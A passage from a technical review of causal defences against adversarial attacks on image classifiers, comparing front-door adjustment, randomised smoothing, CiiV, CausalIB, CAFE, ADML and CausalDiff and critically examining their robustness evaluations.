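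If we instead smooth the unadjusted predictor by flipping the smoking record with a probability of 25%, its output becomes 0.75 × 0.78 + 0.25 × 0.22 = 0.64 for smokers and 0.36 for non-smokers. These figures are close to the adjusted ones only by coincidence. In a population where the gene has no influence on who smokes, the observed probabilities are already the true 0.62 and 0.38. Front-door adjustment does not change them, but smoothing changes them to 0.56 and 0.44. Smoothing halves the difference between smokers and non-smokers in both populations, regardless of its cause.

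Adjustment can even make an attack more effective. Suppose only 10% of the gene's carriers smoke, compared with 90% of everyone else. The harm from the gene now hides the harm from smoking, and the observed probability of cancer is 0.46 for smokers and 0.54 for non-smokers. The adjusted figures are again 0.62 and 0.38. Changing the smoking record moves the unadjusted output by 0.08 and the adjusted output by 0.24, so an attacker can move the adjusted predictor three times as far, even though it estimates the effect of smoking correctly.

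Adjustment thus corrects a bias that the predictor would learn from its training data, while smoothing limits how much a change in the input can affect the output. Only smoothing comes with a certificate, which does not cover every prediction. With a 25% chance of flipping, the smoothed output must be above 5/6 to guarantee that a single change to the record will not alter the prediction. The 0.64 above is well below that threshold, and the attack succeeds, moving the output to 0.36. *Interpretable but Fragile?* applies the same kind of random flipping to the named attributes of birds. More flipping can enlarge the certified radius there while lowering accuracy.

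| | Front-door adjustment | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| What it averages over | Mediator values for this input, and other inputs from the population | Noisy copies of this input or its features |
| What someone must observe | Input, mediator and label together | Only the classifier's outputs, plus a bound on the encoder if the noise is in latent space |
| What it guarantees | The causal effect, if the four front-door conditions hold | The same prediction throughout the certified radius, with a stated confidence |
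| What can still go wrong | An attacker can change the input or the mediator | The stable prediction may be wrong or rest on a spurious signal |

The assumptions behind smoothing are also easier to check than those behind front-door adjustment. One cannot tell from a network's output whether its features meet the front-door conditions. In smoothing, the defender knows the noise distribution because they chose it, and the Lipschitz constant or IBP bound follows from the encoder's weights.

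Smoothing usually needs far more computation than front-door adjustment. CausalPC makes 100 predictions per input and CATT only adds an attention layer, whereas a smoothing certificate typically takes 100,000 predictions. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time needed for prediction and certification smoothing's main weakness. Both methods also reduce accuracy, because adjustment gives up useful correlations and smoothing hides details the classifier needs.

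### Where the two could meet

Smoothing works with any base classifier, so the simplest way to combine the two methods is to train an adjusted classifier and then smooth it. In the smoking example, flipping the record with a probability of 25% turns the adjusted 0.62 and 0.38 into 0.56 and 0.44. Adjustment removes the confounding, and smoothing then halves the remaining sensitivity. GLEAN takes a similar approach but uses invariance training instead of adjustment.

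CausalPC could serve as the base classifier for randomized smoothing of point clouds. Since Cohen and colleagues' theorem allows a random classifier, each noisy cloud would need only one structure and one reconstruction. Certification would then take about 100,000 runs instead of ten million. The certificate would cover attacks that move points, within the L2 radius, but not attacks that add or delete points. CausalPC would also have to learn to classify noisy clouds, or the radius would be too small to be useful.

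A more ambitious design would add the noise to the mediator, after an encoder with a known Lipschitz constant. The constant would limit how far a small change to the image could move the mediator, a limit the front-door formula does not provide. The noise would also satisfy one of the front-door conditions by giving every mediator value some probability for every input. But it would not make the features a genuine mediator, because people label images before the network computes any features. An exact front-door estimate would then return only the overall class frequencies, as P(Y|do(X)) does under CausalAdv's graph. The mediator would have to be something the labellers responded to, such as the visible parts of an object.

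## CiiV: random masks as an instrumental variable

CISS draws its noise at random, so the noise is independent of any confounder, as an instrumental variable must be. CiiV (causal intervention by instrumental variable) uses random masks on an image as its instrument. Tang, Tao and Zhang proposed it in 2021 in *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*. They reported that on CIFAR-10 it matches adversarial training under AutoAttack without training on adversarial examples. However, they describe no attack that averages over the randomness, so its true robustness may be lower than reported. Three later methods apply tools from econometrics to a network's features or to the perturbation.

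### Confounders that nobody can see

The causal graph for CiiV is

$$C \to X,\qquad C \to Y,\qquad R \to X \to Y$$

where X is the image, Y the prediction, R the mask, and C a pattern that accompanies a label, such as a local texture or a faint shadow. Tang and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises the digit 1 by counting vertical edges. An attacker can add a few edges much more easily than redraw the digit.

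The CiiV paper rejects the other ways of estimating a causal effect. A randomised experiment would require control over the causal features. Back-door adjustment needs an observed confounder, and front-door adjustment needs an observed mediator, but here both are patterns too faint to see.

They explain attacks by arguing that a permitted perturbation does not change what the image shows, so it leaves P(Y|do(X)) unchanged. Any change in the output must then come from the confounding effect, which they define as the difference between P(Y|X) and P(Y|do(X)). This assumes what they should prove, because it counts any change that a small perturbation makes to the output as confounding. By this reasoning, confounding would include even the quirks of single networks that Crawford and colleagues measured, which predict nothing in the data.

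To illustrate the theory, Tang and colleagues built a toy dataset of 12,000 images. Each image is labelled by whether it contains a triangle, a square or a circle, and also contains small coloured blocks. In triangle images, each block has an 80% chance of being blue and a 10% chance each of being green or red. Blocks in square images are mostly green and those in circle images are mostly red, with the same 80% probability.

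PGD attacks on an ordinary network barely changed the shapes but did change the colours. Blue and red blocks in images of triangles and circles turned green, and images of squares turned entirely red. Attacks on a network trained with CiiV changed the shapes and left the colours roughly the same.

The images fit the theory, but the perturbation budget was 128/255, sixteen times the usual one, and the blocks are plainly visible. Tang and colleagues also show examples instead of counts. Testing both networks on images with the colours reversed would have directly measured how much they rely on colour.

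### What an instrument does

An instrumental variable makes it possible to estimate the effect of X on Y even when their confounder is hidden. The instrument must affect X, be independent of the confounder, and affect Y only through X. Kim, Lee and Ro (2023), in *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network*, give an example from economics. Education and earnings have hidden common causes, such as ability and family background. Growing up near a college makes people more likely to study, but presumably has no link to their ability and no other effect on their earnings. Under these assumptions, if people who grew up near a college earn more, the difference must come from education.

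Tang and colleagues work out the linear case:

$$x = w_{cx}c + w_{rx}r + b_x,\qquad y = w_{xy}x + w_{cy}c$$

Here b_x is the part of x that depends on neither c nor r. If r changes while c stays the same, the confounding term cancels when one output is subtracted from the other, which leaves

$$\frac{y_i - y_j}{x_i - x_j} = w_{xy}$$

Suppose that y = 2x + 3c and x = c + r, where c and r are independent and have equal variance. Fitting a line to observed pairs of x and y gives a slope of 3.5, because x depends on c, which also affects y directly. If c is held at 1 and r changes from 0 to 1, x rises from 1 to 2 and y rises from 5 to 7. The ratio of the change in y to the change in x is 2, which is the true effect of x on y.

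For images, Y could be the true label or the network's prediction. If Y is the true label, the mask doesn't change it, so the estimated effect is zero, as under CausalAdv's graph. If Y is the prediction, the mask can change it, but the network receives only the image, so C can affect Y only through X. The arrow C → Y then disappears, and there is no hidden confounder. In that case, the ratio would describe how the network responds to the image, including any fragile textures it has learned to use.

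### The masks and the consistency loss

CiiV does not actually compute the ratio, because Tang and colleagues say that the subtraction produces conflicting gradients and trains poorly. It uses masks that imitate the retina, which has more receptors at its centre than at its edges. Each mask has one of nine centres, arranged in a three-by-three grid. A pixel at distance z from the centre stays if

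$$g(z) + u > 0.9$$

where u is a random number between 0 and 1, and g falls from 1 as the distance grows.

Let α_r be the share of pixels that mask r keeps. The main assumption is that the causal part of the output grows in proportion to this coverage and the confounding part does not:

$$Y[x_r] \approx \alpha_r\,Y[do(x)] + w_{cy}c$$

The loss compares the outputs for two masks after multiplying each by the other mask's coverage:

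$$L_{CiiV} = \sum_{r_i \ne r_j} \big\|\alpha_{r_j}Y[x_{r_i}] - \alpha_{r_i}Y[x_{r_j}]\big\|$$

Suppose the masks cover 0.8 and 0.5 of the image and the causal effect is 10. Without a confounder, the outputs are 8 and 5, and the loss is |0.5 × 8 − 0.8 × 5| = 0. A constant confounding term of 2 raises the outputs to 10 and 7, and the loss becomes |0.5 × 10 − 0.8 × 7| = 0.6. In general, the loss for a pair of masks is the size of the confounding term times the difference in coverage. CiiV applies this loss to the features just before the final classifier and adds it, with a weight β, to the usual cross-entropy.

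The loss measures whether the network's response to a pattern scales with coverage, not whether the pattern causes the label. The response to a spurious texture that fills the image can scale just as the response to a shape does. If the confounding term of 2 also shrank with coverage, the outputs would be 9.6 and 6, and the loss would be zero. Conversely, the loss would penalise the network for using a dog's nose, a legitimate clue that one mask may keep and another may partly hide.

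Tang and colleagues argue that the masks still meet the second condition for an instrument. They assume that causal features are global structures that change consistently from mask to mask, while adversarial patterns are local and collapse. This does not quite match their formula, in which the confounding term is the same under every mask. They also limit the claim to fragile patterns, excluding confounders such as a keyboard that usually appears next to a monitor, because an attacker is not allowed to add or remove a keyboard. CiiV therefore does not address background confounders such as the grass behind the cow.

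The published masks also seem too mild to do what the worked example requires. On a 32 × 32 image, the default formula keeps every pixel near the centre and roughly 70 to 80% of those in the farthest corner, so each of the nine masks keeps about 95% of the image. Because these coverages are so similar, a constant confounding term of 2 adds only about 0.02 to the loss, which then does little more than penalise differences between the features of two altered copies. An alternative formula for g in the appendix keeps over 99% of the pixels, yet accuracy under AutoAttack falls only from 43.23% to 41.05%. Unless the code uses stronger masks than the formulas describe, most of CiiV's measured robustness must come from something else.

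The likely source is a second random operation. Before applying the mask, CiiV makes N copies of the image, adds random offsets between −ω and ω, sets negative values to zero and averages the copies:

$$x_r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N r \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(x+\varepsilon_i)$$

Tang and colleagues describe this as imitating the eye's response to different light levels. They set N to 3 and ω to 0.9 on the CIFAR datasets. They say a larger N leaves less distortion, which suggests that each pixel gets its own offset. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the averaged noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.3 before the cut at zero, slightly more than the 0.25 they use for randomised smoothing in their comparison.

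### Accuracy alone and with adversarial training

The main experiments use a ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255. Mini-ImageNet has 100 classes, and Tang and colleagues scaled its images to 64 × 64 pixels. Each cell gives percentage accuracy on clean images, then under PGD-10, then under AutoAttack.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.42 / 0.04 / 0.0 | 74.53 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 71.17 / 0.01 / 0.0 |
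| Randomised smoothing | 83.44 / 47.06 / 40.10 | 54.63 / 20.21 / 18.50 | 52.15 / 13.25 / 6.93 |
| CiiV | 86.89 / 50.75 / 43.23 | 58.88 / 23.63 / 23.05 | 49.18 / 9.02 / 8.73 |
| Adversarial training | 83.94 / 47.19 / 43.18 | 56.48 / 22.56 / 20.04 | 49.79 / 16.57 / 13.52 |
| CiiV with adversarial training | 81.35 / 59.72 / 54.21 | 51.73 / 33.85 / 32.01 | 42.85 / 25.46 / 19.30 |

Under AutoAttack, CiiV alone ties with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, beats it by 3 points on CIFAR-100 and trails it by almost 5 on mini-ImageNet. Adding CiiV to adversarial training raises AutoAttack accuracy by 6 to 12 points but lowers clean accuracy by 3 to 7. Combining CiiV with RandAugment, a standard set of random image changes that is not a defence, also raises AutoAttack accuracy, from 8.73% to 18.87% on mini-ImageNet.

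In an ablation on CIFAR-100, random augmentation alone gives 18.32% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost the same as randomised smoothing, and adding the consistency loss raises this to 23.05%. If the attacks are sound, the loss makes a real contribution, but the gain could come from ordinary consistency between noisy copies. Training with equal coverages in the loss would test this.

### Did the attacks account for the randomness?

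Tang and colleagues followed a published checklist for spotting weak evaluations. PGD-10 lowered accuracy more than single-step FGSM, which left CiiV with 64.44% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Untargeted attacks succeeded more often than targeted ones, and strong attacks reduced accuracy to zero when the budget was large enough.

They also tried four attacks that use no gradients, at twice the usual budget, and CiiV kept at least 85.60% accuracy on CIFAR-10. We can infer little about gradient masking from this because the attacks were weak. One of them, SPSA, estimates gradients from the network's outputs. An undefended network kept 68.60% accuracy against SPSA, but only 0.04% against PGD with half the budget.

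At ten PGD steps, CiiV alone was more robust than adversarially trained networks. Accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, but by then the adversarially trained networks were more robust. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is because those networks had seen adversarial examples in training. It could also be that ten steps are too few for the attack to find a reliable direction through the noise.

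The mask is a differentiable multiplication, so gradients pass through it, but each gradient depends on one random draw. Tang and colleagues do not mention averaging attack gradients over many draws, a test that is missing for CausalPC too. They call CiiV robust to adaptive attacks based on tests with AutoAttack, which was not designed for CiiV. Buntender, who modified the attack's code in *AutoAttackFix*, explains that the default AutoAttack underperforms on models with random outputs. AutoAttack checks only once whether a perturbation succeeds, so it may keep one that fails on the next draw.

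CiiV's results also depend heavily on the amount of noise. With N = 5, accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 is 37.87%. It rises to 43.23% with N = 3 and to 57.25% with N = 1, while clean accuracy falls from 88.29% to 82.44%. The 57.25% is well above the roughly 50% that Dong and colleagues and Luo and colleagues reached with adversarial training on the same type of network. An attack that averages over draws would show whether the noise makes the network more robust or only hides its gradients.

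The CiiV paper lists no conference or journal and seems to have remained a preprint. A search found only one re-test, by Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022), who proposed a competing method in *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*. With a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, they measured 34.20% for CiiV under AutoAttack, while Tang and colleagues reported 38.24%. Their clean accuracy was higher, at 92.05% against 87.25%, so they may have used milder noise. The re-test broadly supports the reported figures but used the same kind of attack, so it doesn't settle the question of randomness.

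### Causal Information Bottleneck: noise in the features

Hua and colleagues moved the instrument from the image to the features. Their method, CausalIB, builds on the variational information bottleneck (VIB), which trains a network to keep what its features Z reveal about the label and discard the rest of the image. It represents each image by a Gaussian distribution over features instead of a single vector. CausalIB treats the Gaussian noise as the instrument and adds a second term to the loss:

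$$L = -I(Z;Y) + \alpha\,I(Z;X) + \beta\sum_{i\ne j}\|w_i - w_j\|,\qquad w_i = \frac{Y[x_{r_i}] - Y[x]}{r_i}$$

I denotes mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Each w_i is the change in output per unit of noise for one random draw r_i, and the loss encourages this slope to be the same for every draw.

This encourages the network to respond linearly to small changes in its features, but it does not penalise reliance on style. Hua and colleagues derive the loss from a linear model in which all the w_i are equal however strongly style affects the output, and the causal term is therefore always zero. They acknowledge that a linear causal model cannot describe a deep network accurately.

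The term still improves the measured results. On MNIST, with a budget of 50/255, adding the term at the chosen weight raised PGD-20 accuracy from 38.98% to 53.71%, but a larger weight lowered accuracy to 20.49%. On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, an older and smaller network, CausalIB reached 28.7% under AutoAttack, compared with 18.60% for VIB and 26.33% for CiiV. With a WRN-34-10, CausalIB's lead over CiiV was only 0.5 points.

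Adversarial training reached 61.20% accuracy against PGD-20 on CIFAR-10, compared with 35.89% for CausalIB. VIB, the method underlying CausalIB, also shows signs of gradient masking. FGSM reduced VIB's accuracy slightly more without access to its weights (to 39.40%) than with access (to 41.89%). Hua and colleagues cite earlier work that found obscured gradients in such networks.

### Adversarial instrumental variable regression

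Kim and colleagues (CVPR 2023) use an attack's effect on a network's features as the instrument. If an adversarially trained network has features F_nat for a clean image and F_adv for the attacked version, the instrument is Z = F_adv − F_nat and the treatment is F_adv. The outcome is a set of "causal features" from which the rest of the network would predict the right label despite the attack.

To find these features, they train two small networks against each other. A valid instrument should be unrelated to the errors of a correct causal model, so no function of the instrument should help predict those errors. Training pushes one network, g, towards altered versions of Z that expose errors, and the other, h, towards corrections that remove them:

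$$\min_h \max_g\; \mathbb{E}\big[(\log G - \Omega(h(g(Z))))\cdot\Omega(g(Z))\big] - \big|\mathbb{E}[Z-g(Z)]\big|^2$$

G is the true label, and Ω(ω) gives the log-probabilities that the rest of the network computes from F_nat + ω. The last term keeps g's output close to real feature changes.

The correction h works only if one has both the clean and the attacked image, so it cannot protect a deployed classifier. Kim and colleagues instead find a perturbation within the budget that makes the clean image give nearly the same prediction as the causal features. They then train a new network with an existing defence's loss plus a regulariser, which they call CAFE:

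$$L_{defence} + \mathrm{KL}\big(f(F_{causal})\,\|\,f(F_{adv})\big)$$

Here f stands for the layers after the features. The extra term pulls the prediction on the attacked image towards the prediction on an image altered to favour the right label. UIAT does something very similar with inverse adversarial examples and no instrument, but Kim and colleagues do not compare the two.

Kim and colleagues' checks of the conditions for an instrument are weak. To show that Z affects the outcome only through the treatment, they feed Z alone to the rest of the network, get 0.0% accuracy on every dataset, and conclude that Z carries no helpful information about the label. But guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, so a score of zero means that Z consistently leads the network away from the true class. This is expected because the attacker computes the perturbation from the image and its label.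 For the same reason, Z is unlikely to be independent of the confounders. They cite the partial robustness of adversarially trained networks as evidence of independence, but it does not establish this.

CAFE's results are more convincing than its causal justification. Kim and colleagues added CAFE to five forms of adversarial training, with three networks and three datasets. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose in all 45 combinations, by 0.6 to 3.9 points. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it rose from 43.0% to 46.2% for Mądry's method. For TRADES, it rose only from 46.1% to 46.7%, and clean accuracy fell by 2.3 points. As with HICAT, the finished network has no extra component, so AutoAttack is a fairer test here than it is for CiiV.

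### Adversarial double machine learning

The same three researchers, Lee, Kim and Ro, presented another method at ICCV 2023 in *Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerability through Causal Parameter Estimation by Adversarial Double Machine Learning*. They observe that some classes are much easier to attack than others, and that the pattern is similar across architectures and defences. They want to measure this vulnerability as a causal effect and reduce it.

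Double machine learning estimates the effect θ of a treatment t on an outcome y when observed variables x influence both. For example, a patient's history may affect both the dose of a drug and the patient's blood pressure. One model predicts the outcome from x and another predicts the treatment from x. Comparing what the two models leave unexplained gives the effect:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{(y - \mathbb{E}[y|x])\cdot v}{\|v\|^2},\qquad v = t - \mathbb{E}[t|x]$$

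Analysts fit the models on one part of the data, estimate θ on another and then swap the parts, so that overfitting does not bias the result.

In the adversarial version, ADML, the treatment is a PGD perturbation that has succeeded in changing the prediction. Lee and colleagues derive an effect that grows with the network's gradient and with 1/p − 1, where p is the probability of the perturbation given the image. Minimising that effect directly would take too much computation, so they use a weighted loss instead:

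$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tau\,L_{CE}(f(x+t),y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[L_{CE}(f(x),y)\big],\qquad \tau = \frac{1}{p}-1$$

They cannot compute p, so they use the network's confidence in the wrong class instead. An attack that succeeds with a confidence of 0.4 gets a weight of 1.5, while one that succeeds with 0.8 gets 0.25. They use half of each training batch for the ordinary defence loss and the other half for this one.

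Little of the causal estimate remains after the substitution, because confidence in a wrong class is not the probability of a treatment, and choosing only successful attacks selects on the outcome. Statistical estimation is also unnecessary, because one can measure a perturbation's effect on a network by running the network with and without it. In practice, ADML is adversarial training with extra weight on attacks that only just succeeded.

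Its reported gains are much larger than CAFE's. Lee and colleagues tested eight networks with four forms of adversarial training on three datasets, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose in 95 of the 96 combinations. The figures below are for CIFAR-10. AWP is a form of adversarial training that also perturbs the network's weights.

| Network and base method | AutoAttack, base method | AutoAttack, with ADML |
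|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Mądry | 49.5% | 55.6% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 50.7% | 55.9% |
| WRN-28-10, Mądry | 51.2% | 55.8% |
| WRN-28-10, AWP | 56.8% | 63.1% |

The last result is higher than the 61.32% HICAT reached with synthetic training images, although ADML used none. Such a large gain from reweighting needs independent confirmation. The baselines also vary between the group's two papers. For Mądry's method with a ResNet-18, AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 43.0% in the CAFE experiments and 49.5% in the ADML ones. Differences in training can therefore affect accuracy as much as ADML does.

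In the ablation on a ResNet-18, the gain depends on two details. Without splitting the data, AutoAttack accuracy falls from 55.6% to 51.0%. If the second half of the loss also includes attacks that failed, accuracy falls to 49.2%, slightly below the baseline. The causal account motivates the splitting, but both halves of each batch update the same network, so the split lacks the separation between fitting and estimation that double machine learning requires.

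## CausalDiff: separating the causes of the label with a diffusion model

CausalDiff learns how images are generated in order to separate the factors that determine an image's label from everything else in the picture. It then classifies from the label's factors alone. Its causal approach builds on CAMA, the generative classifier from 2020. *CausalDiff* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an average robust accuracy of 86.39% on CIFAR-10. Its reported accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 is 83.01%, about 20 points higher than ADML's best result. However, later attacks have sharply lowered the reported robustness of similar defences, and nobody seems to have re-tested CausalDiff.

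### CAMA: manipulation as a cause of the image

CAMA's graph gives the image X three separate causes:

$$Y \to X,\qquad Z \to X,\qquad M \to X$$

For handwritten digits, Y is the digit, M is anything an outsider can manipulate, such as the digit's position or rotation, and Z is the rest, such as the writing style. Cheng Zhang, Kun Zhang and Yingzhen Li define a valid attack in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* as an intervention on M that leaves Y and Z alone. Their model follows the graph:

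$$p(x,y,z,m) = p(y)\,p(z)\,p(m)\,p(x|y,z,m)$$

CAMA is a variational autoencoder (VAE), in which one network infers hidden variables from an image and another rebuilds the image from them. During training on clean images, M is fixed at 0, written do(M=0). To classify a new image, CAMA estimates how probable the image would be under each label, then uses Bayes' rule to convert these estimates into label probabilities.

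CAMA can also adapt at test time by fine-tuning only the parts of the network that handle M on unlabelled manipulated images. On MNIST, this raised accuracy under FGSM and PGD by 20 to 40 points. But the fine-tuning used all the attacked test images, and a real defender would rarely have that many. The attacks also appear to target the network as it was before fine-tuning.

CAMA's causal graph does not cover attacks that follow the gradient. It treats M and Y as independent, but the attacker uses the label Y to choose M. Zhang, Zhang and Li acknowledge that their design excludes attacks that depend on the label and the network.

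CAMA's other limit is its low accuracy on photographs. The CAMA paper reports in an appendix that VAE-based classifiers of this kind get less than 50% of clean CIFAR-10 images right. It therefore tests CAMA on only two of the ten classes, aeroplanes and frogs, where CAMA reached 88.85% clean accuracy, compared with 95.60% for an ordinary network. Zhao, Pisu and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification*, later measured CAMA's accuracy at below 50% on the full CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their own generative classifier avoids the problem by using features from a pretrained network as well as the image. CausalDiff replaces the VAE with a diffusion model.

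### The graph and the diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Training adds Gaussian noise to an image, with a strength set by a timestep t, and a network ε_θ learns to predict that noise. The model generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Its prediction error on an existing image also indicates how probable that image is, with a smaller error meaning a higher estimated probability.

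CausalDiff's graph is CausalAdv's division into content and style with different letters:

$$S \to Y,\qquad S \to X \leftarrow Z$$

In a picture of a horse, S would include the shape of the eyes, ears and nose, and Z would include the colour of the coat and the background. Unlike CAMA, CausalDiff has no variable for the manipulation, because Zhang and colleagues want a defence that does not depend on knowing the attack.

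An encoder computes S and Z from the image, and both then steer the diffusion network. If h is a layer's output at some timestep, the steered output is

$$z_s\,h + s_b$$

where z_s is computed from Z and s_b from S. Z therefore rescales the features and S shifts them. Zhang and colleagues expect a shift to change what the image shows and rescaling to act more like a change of style.

### The information-bottleneck objective

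The objective starts from the mutual information between the two factors and the observed image and label, which Zhang and colleagues expand as

$$I(S,Z;X,Y) = I(S;Y) + I(S,Z;X) - I(X;Y) - I(S;Z)$$

They drop I(X;Y), which depends only on the data, and subtract λI(S,Z;X) as a bottleneck that limits how much of the image the factors retain. Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for images, so training minimises a loss built from bounds on them:

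$$\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,s,z)-\epsilon\|^2 + \gamma\,\mathrm{CE}(s,y) + \eta\,I_{CLUB}(S;Z) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(s,z|x)\,\|\,N(0,I)\big)$$

Each term is meant to prevent a different failure:

- The noise-prediction error falls when S and Z describe the image well. This stops the encoder from keeping only a few signals that happen to predict the label, as an ordinary classifier can.
- The cross-entropy trains S to predict the label. Without it, the label's factors could end up in Z.
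- I_CLUB is an estimated upper bound on the information that S and Z share. A small network predicts S from Z, and the penalty grows if it does better on pairs from the same image than on mismatched pairs. This discourages storing the same information in both.
- The KL term pulls S and Z towards a standard normal distribution. This stops them from storing every detail of the image, including an attacker's perturbation.

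The weights are γ = 0.01, η = 0.00001 and λ = 0.01. Zhang and colleagues say that the I(S;Z) term distinguishes their objective from the usual one for such models. But their derivation assumes that S and Z are independent in one step and not in another. If they are independent, I(S;Z) is zero, and if they are not, a correct expansion does not contain the term. The penalty may still be useful, but it is an extra constraint that does not follow from maximising the information.

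### Can the data identify S and Z?

A model is identifiable if the data determine a single division into S and Z, apart from harmless changes of notation. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 theorem that guarantees this under "mild conditions", but they do not check whether CausalDiff meets them.

The loss alone does not rule out other divisions of the information between S and Z. Suppose Z contains the colour of a horse's coat, and the colour is independent of everything else in S and Z. Moving it to S would leave the image just as easy to reconstruct and the label just as easy to predict. S and Z would still be independent, and their combined distribution would not change. Only the difference in how S and Z steer the network favours one division over the other.

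Spurious correlations cause a worse problem. If cows usually stand on grass, putting the cow in S and the grass in Z makes the two factors dependent, which the loss penalises. Moving the grass to S removes this penalty and helps S predict the label. The loss therefore encourages CausalDiff to treat grass as a cause of the label.

Zhang and colleagues plotted S and Z for 5,000 correctly classified test images. The S vectors clustered by class, with some overlap between dogs, cats and birds, while the Z vectors did not. This suggests that Z contains little information about the label, but it doesn't show that S contains only information about the label. The images that the model generated from S alone are more relevant to that question. For a close-up of a brown horse's head, it produced a more generic horse. But these are a few examples, and a better test would measure how well another network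 can predict the background or coat colour from S.

They also built a dataset of 2,000 points that follows the graph exactly. At the largest attack budget, a small causal model kept 71.8% accuracy with separate factors and 61.4% with a single shared one. An ordinary classifier fell to zero at less than a fifth of that budget. So separating the factors helps when the graph is correct, though the model with a shared factor already had most of the improvement over the ordinary classifier. S and Z are independent in these data, so the experiment doesn't test cases where they are correlated, such as cows on grass.

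### Purify, infer, classify

CausalDiff classifies an image in three stages. It first purifies the image by changing its pixels to make it more probable. In each of five gradient steps, it adds a small amount of random noise, measures the diffusion model's error when predicting without S and Z, and adjusts the pixels to reduce that error.

CausalDiff then looks for the S and Z that best explain the purified image. The encoder provides a first guess, and ten gradient steps adjust S and Z to reduce the prediction error, averaged over several noise levels. Finally, a small classifier predicts the label from S alone. Ideally, any remaining perturbation ends up in Z, where it cannot affect the predicted label.

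Adjusting S and Z greatly increases measured robustness. When Zhang and colleagues classified directly from the encoder's first estimate, without purification, clean accuracy was 91.99% but accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.00%. With the ten gradient steps, the figures were 91.21% and 69.14%.

### Accuracy under the three attacks

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The CIFAR-10 average covers AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, AutoAttack with an L2 budget of 0.5, and StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values, with a budget of 0.05. Zhang and colleagues tested 512 randomly chosen images. DiffPure adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. RDC purifies the image and then compares how well a diffusion model fits it under each label.

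| Method | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, L2 | StAdv | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMA | 32.19 | 3.38 | 5.53 | 27.54 | 12.15 |
| Adversarial training with synthetic images | 93.36 | 70.90 | 69.73 | 2.93 | 47.85 |
| DiffPure | 87.50 | 53.12 | 75.59 | 12.89 | 47.20 |
| RDC | 89.85 | 75.67 | 82.03 | 89.45 | 82.38 |
| CausalDiff | 90.23 | 83.01 | 86.33 | 89.84 | 86.39 |
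| CausalDiff without adjusting S and Z | 83.20 | 74.61 | 75.59 | 82.23 | 77.48 |
| CausalDiff without purification | 91.21 | 69.14 | 84.96 | 91.21 | 81.77 |

CausalDiff has the best result under each attack among the complete methods. But StAdv fooled it on only two of the 512 images, and on none when CausalDiff was run without purification. Accuracy under an attack that fails this completely is weak evidence of robustness. StAdv also greatly affects the comparison with adversarial training. If StAdv were excluded, adversarial training would average 70.3% and CausalDiff 84.7%.

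RDC has no causal graph, yet it reaches 82.38%, compared with CAMA's 12.15%. Both methods score each label by how well it explains the image, so the gap suggests that most of the progress since 2020 comes from better generative models.

The other two headline figures are calculated differently. The 82.62% on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, is the average of 80.86% under each version of AutoAttack and 86.13% on images with artificial fog, which is not adversarial. The best adversarially trained network averaged 77.69%. The 56.25% on CIFAR-100 comes only from AutoAttack at 8/255. CausalDiff beats RDC by 3.1 points on this test, but its clean accuracy is only 65.62%, compared with RDC's 80.47%. With 512 images, each robust accuracy has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the lead could be due to chance. The CIFAR-100 results for all the diffusion-based methods are whole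 multiples of 1/128, so the test may have used as few as 128 images.

Zhang and colleagues also re-tested CausalAdv, with puzzling results. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, they measured 8.76% accuracy for CausalAdv-T and 24.36% for CausalAdv-M, while the CausalAdv paper reported 54.09% and 51.56%. Under StAdv, the re-tested networks had 75.60% and 48.60% accuracy, and DICE, another causal method, had 82.46%. The four adversarially trained networks without a causal method had at most about 5%. Zhang and colleagues probably trained CausalAdv differently, so these figures are weak evidence against it.

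### How much does the causal split add?

Purification followed by an ordinary classifier reaches 74.61% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, and adjusting S and Z raises this by 8.4 points. But clean accuracy rises by almost as much, from 83.20% to 90.23%. The attack lowers accuracy by 8.6 points with the ordinary classifier and by 7.2 with the full method. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from classifying purified images better, whether or not they were attacked. Training the ordinary classifier on purified images might achieve much the same, but the ablation does not include that control.

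Much of the benefit of purification comes from a change unrelated to causation. An earlier method that purified images with the same type of diffusion model reached 53.32%. Zhang and colleagues attribute their improvement over it to using only the 50 lowest noise levels, because heavier noise hides the difference between clean and attacked images.

The clearest test of the causal split is to remove the penalty on information shared by S and Z. Without purification, this lowers accuracy from 69.14% to 65.04%, a difference of 21 images out of 512. Penalties larger than the one CausalDiff uses made the diffusion model collapse.

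### Why diffusion defences are hard to test

Even these modest differences depend on the attacks being strong enough. A gradient attack on a diffusion defence has to compute gradients through many runs of a large network, which takes a lot of memory, and the random noise changes the gradient each time. The DiffPure paper saved memory with the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient without storing every step. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) questioned whether this was the best way to attack such defences. *ADBM* (2024) describes the original attack as flawed and two later re-tests as insufficient, because one did not compute the full gradient and the other used too few steps or random draws.

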